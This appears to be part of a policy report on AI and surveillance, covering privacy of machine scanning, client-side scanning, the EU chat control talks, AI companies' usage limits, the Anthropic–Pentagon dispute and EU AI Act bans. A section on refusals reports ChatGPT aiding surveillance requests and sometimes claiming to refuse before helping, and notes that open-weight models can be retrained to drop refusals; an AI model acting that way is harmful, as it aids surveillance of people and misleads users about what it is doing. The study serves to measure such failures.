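Supporters of mass scanning often say that it hardly affects privacy because a machine does nearly all the reading. The American judge Richard Posner made this argument in the *Washington Post* in December 2005, days after the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA was intercepting some Americans' communications without warrants. He wrote that computers first sift the data for names, phone numbers and other details of possible value. He argued that this sifting doesn't invade privacy, because "a computer is not a sentient being", and that it keeps officials from reading most private data. The law professor Orin Kerr argued the same year that a search of computer data happens when the data is exposed to human observation.

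Monitoring by software can seem less intrusive than monitoring by a person. Few people feel that a spam filter has read their letters, though it processes every email. But Schneier argued in a 2014 essay that a computer is different from a dog that sees you undressed, because the computer, unlike the dog, may remember the details and tell someone.

The harm from monitoring comes from what happens to the information, so it makes little difference that the software reading it has no feelings. The computers Posner described matched names and numbers, but a language model can tell that two colleagues are comparing pay, and an agent can report them, as the SurveilBench tests showed. Software can also lock an account or lower someone's score before any person has read the information.

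Posner's comparison also wrongly assumes that without computers, officials would have to read everything themselves. They would read very little, so a model that flags messages shows them private ones they would probably never have found.

European law is closer to the critics' view. The preamble to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), which contains the EU's interim rules on scanning messages for child abuse, states that automated scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, including those it never flags. It adds that the technology should not be able to "deduce the substance" of messages. Software that compares images with known abuse images can meet that condition, but a language model checking conversations for grooming can hardly do so, because it works by interpreting what people mean.

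The European Court of Human Rights took a middle position in 2021, holding that bulk interception interferes with privacy from the start but that the interference grows as the process moves towards human examination. This seems the most sensible view. Posner was right that a human reader usually makes the intrusion worse. He also proposed in 2006 that the government be allowed to use intercepted information only for national security, a limit that would matter even more now.

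### Structured transparency

Some designs let a watcher learn one useful fact without seeing anything else. A drug-sniffing dog at an airport works this way. In 1983 the US Supreme Court ruled that a dog's sniff of luggage was not a search, partly because it revealed only whether drugs were present.

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Andrew Trask and colleagues develop this into a general approach to controlling who can learn what, when and for which purpose. They point out that ordinary sharing reveals too much because one fact usually comes bundled with others, and because whoever receives a copy can use it for something else.

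Suppose a security agency wants to know whether anyone on its watch list has booked a flight. Normally the airline would hand over its passenger list, or the agency would hand over its watch list. A method called private set intersection avoids both:

1. The airline turns each passport number into a large number *x* and raises it to a secret power *a*. The agency does the same to its own list with a secret power *b*. The arithmetic makes it impractical to work back to *x*.
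2. They exchange the disguised lists, and each applies its own power to the other's.
3. A person on both lists now has the same value on each, because (*x*^*a*)^*b* = (*x*^*b*)^*a*. The agency finds the matches.

If both sides follow the steps, the agency learns nothing about the other passengers except how many there are, and the airline learns only the length of the watch list. Trask and colleagues call this input privacy, one of five properties that a system may need. The other four would work like this:

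- **Output privacy** limits what people can infer from the result. An agency that published the number of matches per flight could add small random errors so that nobody could use the totals to identify a passenger.
- **Input verification** lets the agency check that the airline used its real passenger list, for example through digital signatures.
- **Output verification** lets either side check that the calculation was done correctly.
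- **Flow governance** controls who may change the rules. The software could refuse to run unless both the agency and a judge supplied part of a key.

The method still requires trusting whoever writes the watch list. If the agency added journalists to the list, the airline couldn't tell, because the method hides the list from it. The agency might be able to widen the purpose of the monitoring just by adding names, without any new software. Requiring a judge to approve each entry could prevent this, provided the judge saw the real names and the reasons for including them.

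SecureDNA, a service that screens orders for synthetic DNA, uses a related method. It can check whether an order contains dangerous sequences without learning the rest of the order or revealing its list of hazards to the DNA manufacturer. This makes one of Bostrom's narrower controls less intrusive.

Language models are harder to fit into such designs. Private set intersection protects people because it answers only one narrow question. A model that can answer any question about a set of messages could reveal nearly everything in them to an operator who never saw the originals.

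### Logs of who searched for what

An audit log records who searched, when, for what and why, so that someone else can check. It doesn't hide anything from the person searching. To make tampering visible, each entry can include a short code computed from the previous entry. Anyone who altered an old entry would have to recompute all the later codes, and an outside body with a copy of the latest code would notice the change.

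In 2013, the NSA's inspector general described two cases that show why somebody needs to read the log. One analyst looked up six of a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access, and an audit caught him four days later. Another employee listened to the calls of several foreign women between 1998 and 2003, and was caught only after one of the women grew suspicious.

Logs can also show outsiders how a system's uses have expanded. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of about 12 million searches of Flock's license plate readers and reported in 2025 that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests. The log didn't prevent those searches, and an officer who had typed "investigation" instead of "protest" would have been much harder to find. If an AI agent runs the searches, the log also needs to list every record the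 agent opened. Such logs are sensitive too, because they show whom the police are interested in.

### Scanning before encryption

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. Client-side scanning gets round this by checking messages or pictures on the user's device before encryption.

Apple announced the best-known design in August 2021, to check photos that users were about to upload to iCloud. The phone would compute a code for each photo and compare it with codes for known images of child sexual abuse. The codes were designed to stay the same after a photo was cropped or resized. A form of private set intersection would hide the list of known codes from the user, and hide the results from Apple until an account had about 30 matches. Apple staff would then look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos before reporting anyone.

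The threshold was meant to prevent false alarms. If one innocent photo in a million matched by chance, about 1% of people with 10,000 photos would have at least one false match. Only about one in 20,000 would have two, and practically nobody would have 30. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a malicious person could have caused many at once. Within weeks, researchers had extracted Apple's matching software and produced different images with the same code, so an attacker could have sent someone harmless-looking pictures that counted as matches. Apple's human review was a safeguard against that. The company postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

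In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Hal Abelson and 13 other security experts, including Schneier, set out the main objections to client-side scanning:

- It amounts to bulk interception carried out on everyone's devices, and it can reach files that people never meant to share.
- Users can't check what the scanner is looking for, because the list is secret. A government could add political images to it.
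- A scanner that can search for one kind of content can search for others, so only policy stands in the way of a wider search.
- Attackers can study the software on their own phones, then evade it or create false matches. Every scanner also gives intruders another part of the phone to attack.

Apple's answer to the second objection was to include only codes supplied by at least two child safety organisations under different governments. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then senior technical experts at Britain's GCHQ and its cyber security centre, argued in 2022 that such precautions could make client-side scanning safe enough in many situations. The precautions would make it harder to add an image secretly, but they wouldn't stop a parliament from openly ordering a wider search. A company that has already built the scanner can no longer say it has no way to comply with such an order.

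### The EU proposal to scan private messages

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a law, which critics call "Chat Control", that could have forced services to search private messages, including encrypted ones, for child sexual abuse. The Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on 1 July Text* (2025) warned that compulsory scanning on devices would create new security weaknesses. Muffett's *it is simply not feasible to perform detection* reproduces a letter in which scientists argued that nobody could search for both known and new material among hundreds of millions of users with acceptable accuracy.

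Matching known images is the easier task. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British child protection organisation, calls this technology effective and privacy-preserving, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). Recognising new images, or an adult grooming a child, requires software that classifies content, which is much more likely to make errors.

Temporary rules let companies scan voluntarily while negotiations continue. An earlier version lapsed on 3 April 2026. In the IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026), child protection groups warned of immediate consequences for children. But Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would keep scanning, as Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* reported. New rules followed in July and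 last until 3 April 2028. Parliament secured an exclusion for end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*.

The dispute over the permanent law is now mainly about whom companies may scan and for what. A leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November describes the two sides:

| | Many national governments | European Parliament |
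| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose messages | Those of all users, if the company chooses to scan | Those of particular suspects |
| What to look for | Known images and, for at least nine countries, new images and grooming | Known images only |
| Approval | The company decides | Advance approval, reportedly from a judge |

The governments want to permit mass surveillance by companies, while Parliament wants targeted surveillance. In the cable, Spain's representative supports mass surveillance by citing more than 1,000 abuse videos that campaigners found on TikTok. The videos show that the problem is serious, but they are a weak argument for searching everyone's private messages, because campaigners could find them on a video platform.

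The negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from voluntary scanning. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal by Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, to delete this explicit protection from the rules. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow companies to scan messages on users' devices. It argues that mass surveillance is still unlawful when companies do it voluntarily, and wants searches allowed only with concrete suspicion and a judge's order.

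Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed a new letter against indiscriminate scanning. The seventh round of talks, planned for 8 December, ended without agreement, BRF's *Kampf gegen sexuellen Kindesmissbrauch* reported the next day. Unless the two sides reach a deal, companies can keep scanning unencrypted messages until the temporary rules expire in April 2028.

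## Limits set by AI companies and by law

A language model may refuse to help with surveillance, or its developer's terms may forbid it. In some places the law forbids it too.

### What models refuse

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the models still help with many surveillance requests. In a study published in October 2026, Ayana Hussain and Nicholas Vincent sent ChatGPT 55 such requests in plain language and got substantive guidance for 33 of them (60%). They used the public website between March and May without logging in, as a casual user might, and read every answer themselves.

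ChatGPT helped most readily with physical installations, such as a city's camera network or hidden microphones in a block of flats, giving guidance for six of the seven plain requests about them. It helped with only two of seven requests for automated systems that watch people and act on the results with little human review. One answer outlined a product that would secretly profile employees and estimate how likely each was to resign or file a complaint.

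ChatGPT sometimes said it was refusing and then helped anyway. When asked about a government tool for suppressing protests, it said it couldn't help anyone identify or suppress dissidents, then described how such a system would combine camera footage, phone data and social media to find the organisers. An automatic grader can easily mistake such an answer for a refusal. As a grader, GPT-5 agreed with the researchers' grading 84.5% of the time, and 92.7% once its instructions said that a refusal followed by real help counts as help.

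Hussain and Vincent acknowledge that the 60% figure describes these particular requests and not ChatGPT in general. They developed the requests by trial and error on ChatGPT itself and sent each one only once. Eleven of the 55 requests were about disinformation and censorship, and without them the result is 29 out of 44, or 66%. Some of the others have legitimate uses. For example, a city engineer may need to know how far apart to place cameras. OpenAI doesn't disclose which model answers visitors who haven't logged in, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

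The high refusal rates in Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 are consistent with this result, because they come from tests of a different company's model on different requests. A model can refuse nearly every openly malicious request and still help with one that sounds like ordinary engineering.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing requests, and its developer has no way to notice. Training builds refusals into a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and further training can change them. A company that runs the model on its own servers keeps control of the weights, and it can also filter requests and close accounts. Much surveillance work, such as describing a camera frame, wouldn't trigger a refusal anyway. Qwen3 VL, the image-reading model whose price matched Patel's estimate, has a licence that doesn't restrict what people use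 it for.

### What the companies' policies forbid

Usage policies forbid some things that models will do. ChatGPT wrote code that searches a folder of photos for a particular face, which could help someone sort a family album or find a stranger in pictures taken without consent. Nothing in the request distinguishes these uses, but a policy can allow the first and forbid the second.

The table compares Anthropic's *Usage Policy* with the surveillance clause in OpenAI's policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

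| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face recognition | Forbidden for tracking people without their consent | No face databases without consent, and no live identification in public places |
| Inferring emotions | Forbidden, except for medical or safety reasons | Forbidden at work and in education, with the same exceptions |
| Scoring people | No scores for trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent | No classification by social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data |
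| Predicting crime | No predictive policing | No predictions based solely on personal traits or profiling |

OpenAI's clause closely follows the bans in the EU's AI Act, described below. Anthropic's policy covers more of the methods in this report. It forbids tracking people without their consent through "analysis of previously collected data", which would rule out analyzing a month of purchased phone locations. It also forbids unmasking anonymous accounts to harass or surveil someone, and using Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest. This version took effect on 12 November and, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), draws on new patterns of misuse, including in surveillance, that the company had seen over the past year.

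Consent is a weak safeguard at work. Anthropic's policy allows tracking that people "have agreed to", such as fraud checks on a bank account and apps that a user has opted into. An employer could put a monitoring clause in an employee's contract and argue that the employee agreed by signing it, and the policy doesn't specify whether that counts.

Other companies have set different limits. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reported in 2024 that Microsoft had banned US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. Police in other countries faced fewer limits, but could not use the service for live face recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras in uncontrolled settings. In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms.

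A company has to monitor its customers to find out whether they are breaking such rules. Anthropic does this for ordinary customers and can suspend their accounts. It can also agree to different terms with a government if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Its contract with the Pentagon had such terms and led to a public fight over who sets the limits.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

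US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The fullest account of the dispute is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies mainly on uncontested facts. The Pentagon's terms were looser than the public's and allowed it to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human. Anthropic could enforce these restrictions only through the contract, because it couldn't see what the Pentagon typed.

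In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

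In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) publicly refused on 26 February. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He argued that where such surveillance is legal, this is "only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI. His example was that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he argued that current models were too unreliable. He pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a security risk and the other that it was essential to national security.

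At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that the law allowed Hegseth to restrict only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts. More than a hundred business customers asked the company what the announcement meant for them.

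Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, described Anthropic as a "hostile" party and an unacceptable threat. The next morning Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft of a contract.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, then published some of the wording. The contract allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It ruled out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, but only in line with existing law. The government considers it legal to buy Americans' location data, so that wording might not have prevented the use that worried Amodei. He called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

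A few days later, OpenAI said that it and the Pentagon were adding stronger language. The new clause ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its models under this contract.

The second version closes the largest gap in the first. The word "intentional" could still allow agencies to use messages they collect while targeting foreigners. The clause is also worded as consistent with applicable law, so the Pentagon could argue that it adds no limits beyond existing law. That may explain why the Pentagon accepted it from OpenAI while rejecting a similar limit from Anthropic. But if the Pentagon reads the clause as an independent ban on using purchased data to track Americans, it agreed to much of what Anthropic had asked for.

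### Two courts and two rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the label was arbitrary and went beyond the law Hegseth had cited.

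The evidence for the label was weak. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. By April, the government was also discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

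In April, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, the DC Circuit, refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the label by two votes to one.

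*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the majority's reasons. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in a military operation abroad. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk and had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured AI regulation.

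Both rulings can stand because the government had used two laws, and each court reviewed a different one.

| | California court | DC Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | A 2018 supply chain law, 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Other measures reviewed | Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic | None |
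| Result | Label unlawful | Label upheld |

The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" matters because it is much harder to describe an American supplier as an adversary. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but not forbid a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll.

The courts disagree about motive. Lin concluded from the insults in Trump's and Hegseth's posts, and from their timing, that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The DC Circuit majority saw a contract dispute. Neither court has to follow the other. The government's appeal against Lin's temporary order was on hold until the DC Circuit ruled.

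Lin's reasoning about sabotage is more convincing. A model that refuses a task because of its training may be a bad purchase, but the Pentagon can discover such refusals by testing the model before use. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but that is true of every large language model, so it can't explain why only Anthropic received the label. The majority's point about the military operation is stronger, because a commander needs to know in advance whether a contract permits a use. However, Amodei had told the Pentagon before it imposed the label that Anthropic didn't object to that operation.

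On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the DC Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

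### Whether a supplier or the government should decide

Hegseth argued mainly on democratic grounds that voters elect the president, not Amodei, and that suppliers would have a veto over the military if they could decide which lawful operations their products may support. The DC Circuit majority likewise left it to the president and the secretary of war to decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

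Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, makes a practical objection to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical tool keeps control over lawful military uses. According to Michael, for example, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Having to call would be a serious problem during a missile attack, but the objection is much weaker when applied to the surveillance restriction, because a programme to monitor a whole population takes months to plan.

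Anthropic's supporters reply that refusing to sell something for a particular purpose is not a veto. The Pentagon can buy from someone else, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon switch. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier and objected only to the penalties that went beyond that choice.

A supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" also lets the government's own lawyers decide much of what counts as lawful. The government and a secret court read one law as permitting the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, but in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. A supplier that had agreed to any lawful use in 2010 would have had no grounds to object, and probably would not have known about the programme.

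But a supplier's refusal gives the public little protection. Anthropic couldn't check whether the Pentagon kept to its terms, a competitor signed a contract the same day, and any company can reverse its decision. Neither company's restriction covers mass surveillance of people outside the United States. Amodei argues that domestic surveillance with purchased data is legal only because the law is out of date. If he is right, Congress should change the law, which would bind every supplier and agency.

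Until it does, companies need to be able to refuse without losing more than the contract. Anthropic's refusal showed the public what the Pentagon wanted to be able to do. It is uncertain how well the courts protect such refusals. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Guariglia (2026) welcomes Judge Lin's ruling but notes that it leaves open whether a company's choices about how customers use its technology are themselves protected speech. A future administration that punished a company without insulting it in public might therefore be harder to defeat in court.

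### What the EU's AI Act bans

The European Union has put some limits into law. Its AI Act bans certain uses of AI whoever supplies the model, and these bans have applied since February 2025. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* summarises them for customers. Four of them bear directly on surveillance:

- **Scraping faces.** Nobody may build or expand a face recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV. This ban doesn't extend to text, so it wouldn't stop someone from collecting forum posts to work out who wrote them, although data protection law might.
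- **Reading emotions at work and in education.** The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It applies only to systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm.
- **Predicting crime.** Software may not assess someone's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use it to support a human assessment that rests on objective facts connected to a crime.
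- **Live face recognition.** Police may not use it in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person, preventing an imminent attack or locating a suspect in certain serious crimes.

The wording of the emotion ban leaves a large gap for language models. If Maya worked in Paris, the ban would stop her employer from using her webcam to judge whether she was resentful, but not from having a model infer the same thing from her messages. California's new law would probably prohibit inferring it from messages.

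Police in the EU who want to use an exception for live face recognition need a national law that allows it. They generally also need advance approval from a judge or an independent authority, but in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours. London's use of live face recognition would need to meet these conditions if Britain were still in the EU.

The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company runs them. This could cover the European intelligence officers who search city cameras for people changing their clothes. If police also used the same system to investigate thefts, the exemption would no longer apply. But outsiders can rarely check who uses such a system, so a government could claim the exemption for systems that don't qualify.

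### The postponed duties for high-risk systems

The Act allows many other kinds of surveillance but classes them as high-risk, including software that monitors and evaluates workers, software that looks for cheating in exams, and face searches of recorded footage. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must tell workers before using one.

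Two qualified people must also separately confirm a face search match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities where this requirement would be disproportionate. The second check may add little, because both people look at the same pair of faces.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as monitoring workers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

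The delay makes the distinction between live and recorded footage more important. Police can identify a protester by scanning the crowd as it passes, or by recording it and searching for faces a week later. The live scan is already subject to the ban and its exceptions. The AI Act's main safeguards for the later search won't apply for another year, although data protection law already applies.

### Enforcement in Europe

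Companies that break the AI Act's bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the bans and have been able to impose these fines since August 2025.

The best-known penalties for scraping faces came under the EU's older data protection law. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of pictures from the internet and sold face searches to police. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million, and the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and argued that European law didn't apply to it. A ban with larger fines is also hard to enforce if the company and its assets are outside the EU.

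Governments can be hard to restrain too. In March 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended banned events. Critics argued that this use of face recognition violated the AI Act, since attending a march is not a serious crime. The law's supporters could reply that police would identify people from recordings, which the Act treats less strictly than live identification. Tens of thousands of people still marched in Budapest that June.

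### Bills in the US Congress

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. The pending bills on purchased data and Section 702 would restrict what agencies can obtain or search, whether or not they use AI. A few other bills address the technology directly. The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, first introduced in 2020 but never passed, would stop federal agencies from using face recognition unless Congress expressly allowed it. That would affect the app that immigration officers use to scan people's faces in the street.

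In March 2026, after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed the AI Guardrails Act, which would write restrictions like Anthropic's into law by limiting the Pentagon's use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A law would be easier to enforce than a contract if the supplier can't monitor compliance, because inspectors general and congressional committees can demand access to classified systems.
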